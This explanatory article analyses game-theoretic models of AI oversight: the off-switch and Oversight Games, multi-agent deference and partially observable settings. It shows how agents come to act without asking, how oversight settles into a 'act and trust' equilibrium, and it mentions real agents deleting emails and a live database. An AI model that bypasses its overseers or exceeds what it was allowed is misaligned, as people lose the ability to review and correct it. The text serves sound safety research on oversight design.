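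They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. The proof uses a hypothetical world that is exactly like the real one until the event happens, after which every reward is 0. Until then, no evidence can favor the real world over this one. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps considering the hypothetical world, and causing the event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers.

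The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) / w, where w is the prior probability of the world in which the event ruins everything. If w is 1 in 100,000, the agent needs a β of 0.9999999 to lower the bound to 1%. A β of 0.95 gives no guarantee in this case.

No computer can run the pessimistic agent in general, and the agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones. The golden-handcuffs agent of Ebtekar and Cohen has the same drawbacks. The pessimistic agent is also guaranteed to match its mentor only eventually, not by any particular time. It can do better than the mentor, though. If she chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½ by tossing a coin, the agent learns to pick the larger reward more than half the time.

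The overseer in the off-switch game judges an action the agent proposes, whereas a mentor in these models chooses the action herself. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person watching an agent might fail to recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, even though she would be very unlikely to stumble into it on her own. For unfamiliar and complex tasks, it may therefore be safer for the agent to ask "What would you do?" than "May I do this?", although the first question usually takes the person longer to answer.

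### When another agent might act first

Two agents that would each wait for approval when alone may both act without it when together. An early version of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) illustrates this with two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each system can respond at once, wait for its government's approval, or switch itself off. Each cell lists the payoff to system 1, then the payoff to system 2.

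| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **System 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the other system is off, a system gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting. If the other waits, it gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting. If the other acts, it gets 2 by waiting and 3 by acting. Both waiting and both acting are therefore Nash equilibria, but both acting is worse for everyone. If a system believes the other will act with probability q and otherwise wait, acting is worth 4 − q and waiting is worth 6 − 4q, so it should act if q is more than two thirds. Since the other system reasons in the same way, one system's belief that the other is likely to act can be enough to make the other act.

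This result is less surprising because the two countries have different interests. The published paper's main example has no such conflict. A marketing manager oversees two agents, and all three receive the same payoff. Each agent can launch an advertising campaign, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, so their joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The manager is noisily rational (β = 1), so she would approve a lone campaign worth +1 about 73% of the time.

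These are the payoffs that each agent expects, with agent 1's estimate first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Either agent, if it were the only one, would slightly prefer waiting to launching (0.49 against 0.48). With both involved, agent 1 does slightly better to launch when agent 2 waits (0.41 against 0.39), because launching stops the manager from running only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did, but once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better to launch (0.10 against 0.03). The only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch. They then expect −0.10 and 0.10, although by their own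 estimates they would get 0.39 and 0.40 if both waited.

Agrawal and colleagues also proved that this can't happen if the combined value of the agents' actions is the sum of their separate values. Agents that would wait alone will then also wait together, however many there are, because the other agents' actions add the same amount to each of an agent's options and so don't change which one is best. Refunds to separate customers might meet this condition, but it fails if a refund agent and a voucher agent both compensate the same customer for the same lost parcel.

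When values don't add up, what matters is how much an agent's action would contribute on top of the other's. For a single agent whose belief follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is at least as good as the alternatives if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

With a variance of 1 and a β of 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.48 waits. But if agent 2 launches, agent 1's campaign changes the total by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns. This change has a mean of 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16. The mean is now well above the limit, so agent 1 launches. Even a small departure from additivity can be enough to change the decision. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 would wait if it were alone. If doing both actions added another 0.15, it would act, because the total of 0.55 is over the limit of 0.5.

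The campaign example depends on the manager making mistakes. If she were perfectly rational, waiting would never be worse for an agent, whatever the other agent did and however the values combined, because she could choose whatever the agent would have done or something better. With the noisy manager, each agent stood to gain only about 0.01 by waiting, even when it was alone, so an asking cost of 0.02 would have made it launch.

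The model also leaves out things that might help. The agents decide at the same moment, can't talk to each other, and never revise their beliefs, although each knows that the other disagrees with it about both campaigns. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication, or letting one agent commit to waiting first, could lead both to wait, but warn that agents might misrepresent their intentions. They also propose designing systems so that the agents' payoffs roughly add up. A company that controls both agents could more simply block either campaign from starting until the manager has seen both proposals, so that neither agent could gain by launching first. Two rival countries would have to agree on such a rule and trust each other to keep it.

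## How does the Oversight Game balance asking against acting?

The rule of asking whenever the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking works only if somebody reads the question. A busy manager may approve requests without reading them, and an agent that expects this has little reason to ask. Overman and Bayati designed the Oversight Game to study the agent's decision whether to ask together with the human's decision whether to look. They released it in October 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

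### Two choices at the same moment

The Oversight Game adds a control layer to an AI system that has already been trained and will not be retrained. The system's fixed policy, σ, proposes an action in every state of the world, and the control layer chooses either to act, which carries out the proposal, or to ask. At the same time, the human chooses either to trust, which lets the proposal pass unexamined, or to oversee, which means being ready to examine the proposal and correct or stop it. Below, "the agent" means the control layer, because σ does not choose between acting and asking.

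| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposal goes ahead | The human may keep it, replace it or shut the system down |

The human can change what happens in only one of the four combinations, when the agent asks and she oversees. If the refund agent pays a batch without asking, a manager can't stop it, even if she has set aside the whole morning for reviews. In this game, the human can shut the agent down only after it asks, so safety depends entirely on the agent asking at the right moments.

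Overman and Bayati make the choices simultaneous because people can't watch every decision as it happens. In practice, a person decides beforehand how much attention to give, and an agent saves her effort only if it does some things without permission.

The off-switch game is a special case of the Oversight Game in which there is only one decision, the human always oversees, and she can only allow the action or shut the system down. But in the Oversight Game, the agent's reason for deferring doesn't depend on being unsure what the human wants. The agent can know exactly what is at stake and still ask, because its reward penalises unsafe actions and asking is its only way to prevent one. So the incentive to ask doesn't disappear as the agent learns.

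### Markov games and potential functions

At each step of a Markov game, the players see the current state and choose their actions. The state and the actions determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A reward t steps from now counts for γᵗ as much as one now, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in total. A player's value is its expected total discounted reward, which depends on the agent's policy π_A and the human's policy π_H.

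A potential game has a potential function, Φ, which is a single function of all the players' policies. Whenever one player changes its policy and the others keep theirs, that player's value and Φ change by the same amount. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games in 1996. The Oversight Game uses the definition for Markov games that Leonardos, Overman and colleagues gave in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021).

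When the agent changes its policy, its value V_A and Φ move together, so the difference between them stays the same. That difference can therefore depend only on the human's policy. The same argument applies to the human's value V_H, which gives

V_A = Φ(π_A, π_H) + U_A(π_H)

V_H = Φ(π_A, π_H) + U_H(π_A).

The last terms are called dummy terms. Each is a part of one player's payoff that only the other player can affect.

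The simplest case is a team game, in which both players receive the same reward at every step. The potential is then their shared value, and the dummy terms are zero. Some games with conflicting interests also have a potential, such as one in which drivers choose routes on a crowded road network.

Outside team games, a game can easily fail to have a potential. Leonardos and colleagues describe two players who want to coordinate and who stay in one state as long as both choose a particular action. If either chooses differently, they leave that state permanently. Each round is a potential game on its own, but the whole game has no exact potential, because a player's policy also determines how long it keeps receiving the private part of its payoff. One way to rule this out is to require that actions don't affect which state comes next. The Oversight Game usually can't meet that requirement,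 because an overseer's corrections are supposed to affect what comes next. Overman and Bayati mostly use team games instead.

### Can more autonomy for the agent hurt the human?

Suppose the agent currently asks in some state s and would do better by acting there. Theorem 1 of the Oversight Game guarantees that the switch can't make the human worse off, provided that the game has a potential and meets the ask-burden assumption. This assumption is that

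U_H(π_A with "act" in s) ≥ U_H(π_A with "ask" in s)

for every state s. In words, the human's dummy term doesn't fall when the agent stops asking in one state and does everything else as before. She gets nothing out of being asked as such.

The proof starts with the agent's gain, which equals the change in Φ because the agent's dummy term depends only on the human's policy, and that policy hasn't changed. Φ therefore has not fallen. The change in the human's value is the change in Φ plus the change in her dummy term. Neither is negative, so her value has not fallen either.

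In a team game, the theorem is immediate. The two values are the same number, so whatever raises one raises the other.

When the rewards differ, the ask-burden assumption is essential. Suppose the agent alone loses 0.1 for each question, perhaps because its designers penalise it for asking. In some state, its proposal contains a small mistake that would lose each player 0.05, and the human is ready to correct it. If the agent acts, it avoids the 0.1 penalty but loses 0.05 from the mistake, so it ends up 0.05 better off than if it had asked, while the human ends up 0.05 worse off. This one-step game has a potential, but the potential includes the asking penalty, which doesn't apply to the human. Her dummy term is therefore 0.1 higher when the agent asks, which breaks the assumption. A designer who penalises questions more heavily than the human minds them would create this problem.

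The assumption also fails if people value making a decision themselves and the agent doesn't share that value. For example, an agent deleted a woman's emails when she had asked only for suggestions.

Overman and Bayati give one way to meet the assumption without a shared reward. They assume that oversight always means shutdown, that questions reduce only the human's reward, and that the human values what would follow from each proposed action at least as highly as the agent does. This last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. If an agent gains by avoiding a possible shutdown, the action must be worth something to it, so by assumption the action is worth at least as much to the human. That excludes the case people worry about, in which the agent values an action more than the human does, as when it earns a bonus for every refund, owed or not.

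Theorem 1 covers a change in one state at a time. An extension in the paper's appendix covers a sequence of such changes, as long as each one benefits the agent. Both results hold the human's policy fixed, so they compare acting with asking the human as she currently behaves. If she never looks, asking achieves nothing, and acting can't be worse than asking, however much harm the action does.

### A reward made of safety and effort

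To get a team game, Overman and Bayati give both players the reward

R = −λ · [an unsafe action happens] − c_ask · [the agent asks] − c_over · [the human oversees],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The penalty for an unsafe action is λ. The asking cost and the oversight cost are separate here, since either player can make an effort that the other wastes.

The formula deliberately leaves out the task σ was trained to do, because the human may not know what that task is or may be unable to understand it. She needs to know only which actions are unsafe and how much effort is worth. In one of the paper's examples, an amateur who can't write the program herself can still check that a coding assistant doesn't delete important files.

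By Theorem 2, if λ is large enough and oversight can always produce a safe outcome, the best joint policy never allows an unsafe action. It also has the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing among all safe policies.

To see why, suppose the players let an unsafe action happen in some state. From then on they lose at least λ. If they asked and oversaw at every step, they would lose at most (c_ask + c_over)/(1 − γ). When λ is larger than this, letting the action through can't be best. Without violations, the reward depends only on effort, so the players maximise it by minimising effort. If c_ask and c_over are both 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the penalty λ must exceed 0.2/0.01 = 20. If γ is 0.999, it must exceed 200.

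The safe policy with the lowest total penalty sometimes asks before the system reaches a dangerous step. If one early correction lets the system avoid three dangers, the penalty is 0.2, while waiting and correcting each danger separately would bring a penalty of up to 0.6.

This argument works when σ's proposal in each state is predictable. If σ chooses at random, a larger penalty may be necessary. The paper's appendix assumes that every unsafe policy has at least probability η of ever committing a violation, and it requires λ to exceed (c_ask + c_over)/((1 − γ)η). This bound is too low because the proof counts a violation in full however late it comes, whereas the reward discounts later ones. Suppose that every refund batch in an endless series has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an unsafe payment, and that the agent can't tell which batches do. Any policy that keeps letting batches through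 unexamined will eventually commit a violation, so η is 1 and the formula requires a penalty above 20. But with a penalty of 50, acting loses only 0.05 per batch on average, while asking and overseeing loses 0.2, so the best policy is never to ask. That policy isn't safe in the theorem's sense, though a shop might find the trade acceptable. For the best policy to be safe in this example, λ would have to be above 200.

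### What happens to the task?

R does not reward finishing the job, and after a shutdown every later step scores 0, the best possible score. If a month's work includes ten risky batches, correcting all ten lowers the score by up to 2 in total, while shutting the system down at the first one lowers it by 0.2. An agent that could drop an unsafe proposal on its own would also score better by dropping it than by asking. The model doesn't give the agent that option, although an agent that can recognise an unsafe payment well enough to ask about it could often just not make it.

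Overman and Bayati are clear that Theorem 2 makes no claim about the original task. Theorem 3 adds one, under the assumption that the human's corrections are fairly good. Whenever she replaces an unsafe action, the replacement may reduce the value of the original task by at most ε, if σ carries on from there. The total loss is then at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

If ε is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, this limit is 50, but reaching it would take a correction at every step. With three corrections, the loss is at most 1.5.

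The assumption also lets the human shut the system down and doesn't limit the resulting loss, so ε limits only the loss from replacements. Finding a good replacement is also hardest for the people the model is meant to help. The amateur programmer knows that the assistant mustn't delete the files, but not what it should do instead. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that her answer may prevent the disaster but also stop all progress, which could discourage the agent from asking.

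### One risky state, two equilibria

In one example state, σ proposes an unsafe action. The penalty is 50, each cost is 0.1, and oversight always fixes the problem. Both players receive the same payoff.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **Agent asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome is for the agent to ask and the human to oversee. This is a Nash equilibrium because the payoff falls from −0.2 to −50.1 if the agent alone stops asking or the human alone stops overseeing.

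It is also an equilibrium for the agent to act and the human to trust. If only one of them switches, the result is an unread question or an unrequested review, which adds 0.1 to the loss. They would have to switch together to gain 49.8, and this problem remains even when they share a reward.

Theorem 1 doesn't remove it either. If the human trusts, an agent that switches from asking to acting raises each player's payoff from −50.1 to −50, as the theorem requires, but the violation still happens.

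This matters because the convergence results for potential games promise only some equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues proved that players in a Markov potential game get as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium when they learn independently by policy gradient, each repeatedly making small changes to its own policy in the direction that raises its own value. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) establishes convergence for a variant that was faster in its experiments. In both cases the separate adjustments work because they also raise Φ. But players who only make changes that raise Φ can stop at a local maximum, and Leonardos and colleagues note that their argument doesn't guarantee the absolute maximum.

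*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey of the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, makes the same point with a standard example. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers opera and the other football. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. In another equilibrium, both choose at random, often miss each other, and get two thirds each on average. The survey concludes that "converged to a Nash equilibrium" is not a claim about performance.

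The proofs in the Oversight Game's appendix don't rule out the players converging to acting and trusting. One proof takes the safe policy with the lowest cost, which is therefore safe and low-cost by definition, and shows that neither player can reduce the cost further while keeping the policy safe. Another shows that, with a large enough penalty, every policy that maximises the shared reward is safe. Neither result applies to acting and trusting, because it is unsafe and doesn't maximise the shared reward.

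### How easily do the players end up in the bad one?

With these payoffs, the bad equilibrium is fragile. If the human oversees with probability q, asking lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 but prevents a loss of 50 with probability q, so the agent should ask if q is above 0.002. By the same calculation, the human should oversee if the agent asks with a probability above 0.002. If the agent starts out asking half the time and the human starts out overseeing half the time, they will therefore move towards the safe equilibrium, as they did in Overman and Bayati's gridworld test.

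The danger is greater when less is at stake or attention is more expensive. Let Δ again be the value of a review before costs, and let p be the probability that the agent asks. The agent should ask when

q · Δ > c_ask,

and the human should look when

p · Δ > c_over.

In the refund example, Δ is 6 if the manager makes no mistakes. Suppose asking costs 1 and reviewing costs 2. The agent should then ask if the manager reviews more than a sixth of the time, and she should be ready to review if the agent asks more than a third of the time.

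Now suppose she is tired, which raises the oversight cost to 4. Asking and reviewing together is still worth 7 − 1 − 4 = 2, which is better than the 1 from paying without a review. But her threshold for reviewing has risen to two thirds, so if the agent asks about 60% of such batches, she does better to stop reviewing. Once the agent learns this, it does better to stop asking. A temporary rise in the oversight cost can therefore end oversight permanently, because by the time she has rested, the agent no longer asks questions that would make reviewing worthwhile.

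Learning in small steps also matters. Suppose both players in the −50 table instead switch fully, and at the same time, to the best reply to the other's last move. They begin with an agent that asks and a human who trusts. Asking is useless when the human trusts, so the agent switches to acting, while the human sees a question and switches to overseeing. She is now overseeing an agent that doesn't ask, so both switch back. They can repeat this forever, getting −50.1 every time, even though each switch would have helped if the other player hadn't changed too.

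Language models don't necessarily find the better equilibrium. *DICE* (2026) reports that systems of several language-model agents persistently settled on worse equilibria. It also shows that if the probability of learners doing this doesn't shrink, the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *DICE* therefore recommends that designers choose the equilibrium explicitly.

One way to do this in the Oversight Game is to change the order of the moves. If the human can wait for a question before deciding whether to look, she will look, because looking gives her −0.2 and not looking gives her −50.1. An agent that foresees this will ask. The outcome where the agent acts and the human trusts it can then persist only if the agent expects her to ignore a question she would do better to read.

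Even changing when the oversight cost applies would help. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) applies it only if the agent asks and the human oversees. An agent that acts and a human who is willing to oversee would then get −50 instead of −50.1. Acting and trusting is still an equilibrium, but only just, because the human no longer does worse by being willing to oversee. If there is any chance that the agent will ask, she does better to be willing. A real system could come close to this by alerting the manager when a question arrives, so that she doesn't have to keep checking for one.

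### When the rewards are only nearly the same

Overman and Bayati also prove weaker guarantees for players whose interests differ slightly. One applies when the human's value and the agent's value never differ by more than δ, whatever policies they follow. If the agent gains G by switching from asking to acting, the human's value changes by at least G − 2δ, because the two values can differ by δ in one direction before the switch and by δ in the other after it. If δ is 3 and the agent gains 7, the human gains at least 1. If the agent gains 5, she could lose up to 1. This guarantee therefore rules out a loss for her only when the agent gains at least 2δ.

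The other guarantee concerns the rewards at each step. Each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part that lies between −κ and κ. If a switch from asking to acting benefits the agent, the human loses at most

4κ/(1 − γ).

The private parts can move each player's value away from the shared value by at most κ/(1 − γ). This can happen four times, once for each player before the switch and once for each player after it.

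With private parts of up to 0.1 and a γ of 0.99, the limit on the human's loss is 0.4/0.01 = 40. That is 200 times the penalty for one question and its review, and not far below the penalty of 50 for a violation.

A better proof wouldn't lower the limit, because the worst case can happen. Suppose acting leads permanently to a situation where the shared part is 0.2 lower per step than it would be after asking. The agent's private part is 0.1 per step after acting and −0.1 after asking, and the human's values are the reverse. By acting, the agent loses 20 from the shared part and gains 20 from its private part, so it is no worse off. The human loses 20 from each part, or 40 in total.

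Such cases are extreme because the difference lasts for ever and the players' private interests are exactly opposed. If acting and asking led to the same situation after ten steps, the human could lose at most about 3.8. In one of Overman and Bayati's gridworld tests, the players had separate private penalties of up to 0.5 and still learned to avoid every violation. With penalties that large and a γ of 0.99, the limit on the human's loss would be 200. The guarantee is therefore a poor guide to what usually happens. It also gives very little assurance about the worst case unless the private differences are tiny or the task is short.

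### Assumptions or design requirements?

Overman and Bayati respond to doubts about these conditions by arguing that a designer can build them in. The conditions are specifications for a control layer, and the game doesn't require people and AI systems to already share interests. Instead, they "design the rewards in this game so that cooperation is the natural outcome". This is a good answer for the agent's side, since whoever trains the control layer chooses its reward.

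Someone still has to specify which actions are unsafe. The specification can depend on the state, so it can forbid deleting a live database and allow the same command in a test copy. But then the agent has to know whether it is in the live database or the copy, and the agent at PocketOS didn't. Omissions are also dangerous. If the specification doesn't mention payments to customers under investigation for fraud, making such a payment scores 0 and asking about it scores −0.1 or −0.2, so training would teach the agent not to ask.

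The human's reward is harder to design than the agent's. A company can tell a reviewer that a violation counts as −50, but she may not feel it that strongly. Suppose she bears the whole oversight cost of 0.1 and feels only a thousandth of the harm, or 0.05. She is then better off never looking, whatever the agent does, and the safe equilibrium no longer exists. To restore it, the company would have to make looking easier or make her care more about the result, for instance by checking some of her reviews. The relaxed guarantees don't help because her reward differs from the shared one by almost the whole penalty.

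She may also look and still miss the problem. If she overlooks one unsafe action in ten, asking and overseeing scores −0.2 − 0.1 × 50 = −5.2 in the risky state. That is far better than −50, so asking and overseeing remains an equilibrium, and the agent keeps asking. But no available policy is completely safe any more, so Theorem 2's safety guarantee no longer applies. The shared reward can still favour the policy with the best balance between violations and effort.

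The two players also need somewhere safe to practise, because they learn when to ask and when to look by making mistakes. Overman and Bayati think this is manageable when the human is an expert, such as a doctor who uses an AI system for administrative work and can check everything it does. It is harder when the system is more capable than the person supervising it. They add that keeping a highly capable system inside the control layer is a serious technical problem. The theorems assume that nothing σ does can bypass the choice between acting and asking.

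## What if the agent and the human know different things?

In the off-switch game, the overseer knows exactly what the action is worth to her, but real overseers often know only part of what matters. A shop's manager may know what she promised each customer, while the agent knows what is in the payment records, and neither could judge a refund list alone. Garber and colleagues study such cases in the partially observable off-switch game.

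The moves and the shared payoff are the same as before, asking carries no penalty, and the human is perfectly rational. But the agent and the human each see only part of the situation, and in the basic version neither can tell the other what it has seen.

### The File Deletion Game

Suppose a user wants to delete some files, and her computer runs either version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent has either legacy code, which works properly only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works properly only on version 2.0. Only the user knows the version, and only the agent knows the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

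| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Legacy code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly, but modern code on version 1.0 crashes the computer.

Suppose the agent always waits. If the user has version 1.0, approving is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, approving is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

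If the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, and the user answers as before, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does better, so the best joint plan has the agent sometimes act without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and has exactly the same goals.

The two plans differ in only one of the four cases. When the agent always waits, a user with version 1.0 has to refuse legacy code worth 3, because she can't tell it from modern code that would crash her computer. Running legacy code without asking gains that 3. The code still fails harmlessly on version 2.0, but a user with that version would have approved it anyway. The agent should not always act alone when it knows something the user doesn't, though. If it ran all code without asking, the average payoff would be only 1/2.

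If the agent could say "legacy" or "modern" when it asked, the user would approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the agent would never need to bypass her. An agent that can write a sentence will therefore rarely be in this exact position. The game better models cases where the agent's knowledge is hard to explain or the overseer has no time to read the explanation.

### When one side knows everything the other knows

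If the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows, some optimal plan has the agent always wait for her decision. If the agent knows everything relevant that the human knows, some optimal plan has it never wait. Both results hold even if neither knows the whole situation. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, because the human knows everything the agent knows about the action.

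Unlimited communication leads to the same result. If the agent can report everything it has seen, the human can decide, and if she can tell the agent everything she has seen, the agent can decide. In the File Deletion Game, both arrangements yield 2. So a designer who can choose between them loses nothing by having the agent report to the human, as long as reporting takes no time or effort and the human can take it all in. Those conditions become less realistic as agents learn more, because an agent that has read a hundred thousand lines of code can't pass all of it on to a busy manager.

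The best plan by definition maximises the human's payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that a plan that bypasses her is still a concern, because the payoff in the game may not represent everything she cares about. She may also want to keep the decision for herself, or doubt that the designers specified the payoff correctly. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi has responded to this game by ranking deference above the task, so no gain on the task could justify bypassing her.

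### More information, less deference

Garber and colleagues also proved that extra information or communication never lowers the payoff of the best joint plan. This extends the theorem that free information never hurts a single decision-maker to two parties who share a payoff. Surprisingly, informing the human sometimes makes the agent defer less.

In a variant of the File Deletion Game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

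| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user sees only the first digit of the version number. She refuses if it is 1, because approving is then worth −0.75 on average, and approves if it is 2. The agent can't do better by acting alone, so it always waits, and the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she sees the full version number, she approves on 1.1 and 2.0 and refuses on 1.0. This is right for code B, where she blocks only the crash. For code A, she is wrong on both older versions, refusing an action worth 1 and approving one worth −2. The agent now does best to run code A without asking and wait only with code B, which averages 8/6 (about 1.33), compared with 7/6 (about 1.17) for always waiting. Informing her therefore helps even if the agent must always wait, but the best plan now has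 the agent wait less.

Keeping information from the agent can also backfire. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that offers to fix the bugs in a program but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant can see how many bugs there are.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| **Expert** | −4 | −1 | +2 |

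The best assistant fixes the bugs without asking if there are many, because that helps everyone, and otherwise asks. Novices approve and experts refuse, so all the good fixes and none of the bad ones go ahead, and the average payoff is 11/6. An assistant that can't distinguish "some" from "many" does better to fix the bugs without asking unless there are few. If it asked in both cases, experts would refuse, which would avoid a loss of 1 when there are some bugs but give up a gain of 2 when there are many. The average payoff falls to 10/6, and the assistant asks a third of the time instead of two thirds.

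Messages can reduce deference when there are too few of them. In another of the paper's examples, the agent may observe any of three things. With no messages, it does best to always wait. With three messages, it can report exactly what it saw and again always wait. With two messages, it does best to use them for two of the observations and act alone on the third. It has three things to report and only two ways to report them, and by not asking about one of them it avoids needing a third. The case in which it acts alone can be as common as one likes, so an agent that always waited may almost stop waiting once it gets a second message. (With the printed payoffs, always waiting does equally well, but raising one of them by half breaks the tie.)

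Preventing the human from sending messages can have a similar effect. In an example with 20 equally likely situations, an agent that hears one of two messages from the human waits 40% of the time and acts alone 20% of the time. An agent that hears nothing waits only 20% of the time, but it switches itself off in all the other cases, so it never acts alone. People usually worry about agents acting alone, but an agent that waits less doesn't necessarily do that more often.

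All these results arise because what the agent and the human know determines which sets of situations they can jointly single out for action. New information may let them single out a better set, which may require the agent to wait either more or less than before.

Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common in the real world. They also assume that both parties follow the best joint plan, which may be hard to find. In the paper's full version, they prove that deciding whether any plan reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The examples show that a better-informed person can get a less deferential agent, not that this usually happens. A designer who gives the overseer a better dashboard should therefore test whether the agent asks more often, rather than assume that it will.

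### A robot that sees no point in asking

Tong studies a case where only the human knows how much she values each outcome, and only the agent knows how good its proposal is. As in Overman and Bayati's game, the human can stop an action only if the agent asks.

In Tong's main example, a robot picks items from warehouse shelves, supervised by a floor operator with no background in robotics. The robot proposes a fast retrieval from the top shelf. It can detect from its sensors whether the shelf's bracket is sound or about to give way, but the operator can't read the sensors.

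| Outcome | Value to the operator | Probability if the bracket is sound | Probability if it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| Item falls | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Normal retrieval | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 15% | 0% |
| 30% faster, no incident | +500 | 80% | 0% |
| **Average value** | | **+430** | **−840** |

The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the bracket is failing. To her, the retrieval is worth

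0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 301 − 252 = 49,

so she would let it go ahead. She would stop it only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%.

The robot knows that the bracket is failing, but asking carries a penalty of 100. If the operator treats the question as routine, she still expects a payoff of 49 and approves, so asking achieves nothing. The robot therefore retrieves the item without asking, and the stack probably topples. It does this even though the two share a payoff, it knows about the danger, and the operator could have stopped it without effort (oversight carries no penalty in this example).

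Suppose instead that both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question is then a warning. Once she hears it, her expected value falls from 49 to −840, and she stops the robot. The robot isn't certain that she will, because it gives a 50% chance to her being someone who would want the retrieval to go ahead regardless. Compared with never asking, the average gain per retrieval is

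0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

If the robot were sure that she would want to stop, the gain would be 0.3 × 740 = 222.

When questions are warnings, the robot's decision no longer depends on how likely a hazard seemed beforehand. It should ask about any hazard that has more than a 100/840 chance, or about 12%, of making her want to stop. If only 1% of brackets were failing, she would expect 417 from a retrieval and feel quite safe, but a warning would still change her mind.

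As in the Oversight Game, the robot can't simply drop a dangerous proposal, so the example is more convincing when some people would accept the danger. Tong also describes a coding agent whose boss runs the company but isn't technical. The agent discovers that rewriting the login code would expose a hidden bug that would occasionally prevent users from logging in. Some bosses would accept that for the sake of speed, but the agent doesn't know whether this one would.

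### How a question comes to be a warning

A question can serve as a warning only if the agent stays silent when nothing is wrong. If the robot asked about every retrieval, the operator would learn nothing from being asked. She would approve them all, and each retrieval would be worth 100 less than if the robot had just acted. Tong therefore recommends designing interfaces so that questions are credible, or scarce enough to be informative. This is a reason to ask sparingly even if the overseer has plenty of time and never tires.

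She doesn't have to be sure that the question is a warning. Suppose she thinks there is a probability w that the robot asks only about hazards, and that otherwise it asks equally often but at random. When it asks, the retrieval is worth −840w + 49(1 − w) to her, which is negative once w is above about 5.5%. If only 1% of brackets were failing, w would have to be above 33%, so warnings are hardest to convey where accidents are rare.

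The human can learn from experience to take the robot's questions more seriously. Suppose w, the probability she gives to those questions being real warnings, starts at 3%, so she ignores the first one, and the stack topples or the item falls. Such an accident follows 90% of ignored real warnings but only 27% of ignored random questions, so w rises to about 9%. That is high enough that she will stop the robot the next time it asks about a retrieval.

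Tong analyses repeated rounds in which the same hazard persists. In one version, the robot keeps acting and the operator learns from the results. In the warehouse, a single accident is enough evidence for her to step in, because a sound bracket never causes one. If accidents also happen with sound brackets, she needs more evidence. The expected number of retrievals before she steps in is at least L/η, where L is the amount of evidence she needs and η is the average evidence from one retrieval (both measured in log-odds). Suppose she initially puts the chance of a hazard at 5% and steps in once it exceeds 34%, and accidents follow 20% of hazardous retrievals and 10% of safe ones. By Tong's bounds, the robot then makes an average of between 51 and 67 hazardous retrievals before she steps in.

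In the other version, the robot asks in every round with a hazard, although the operator will ignore the first question and take it into account only from the next round on. The robot loses 100 by asking it and the harm still happens, but afterwards the operator stops each hazardous retrieval if she is someone who would want to. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth (0.5 × 0.9 × 840 − 100)/0.1 = 2,780 more in total than never asking.

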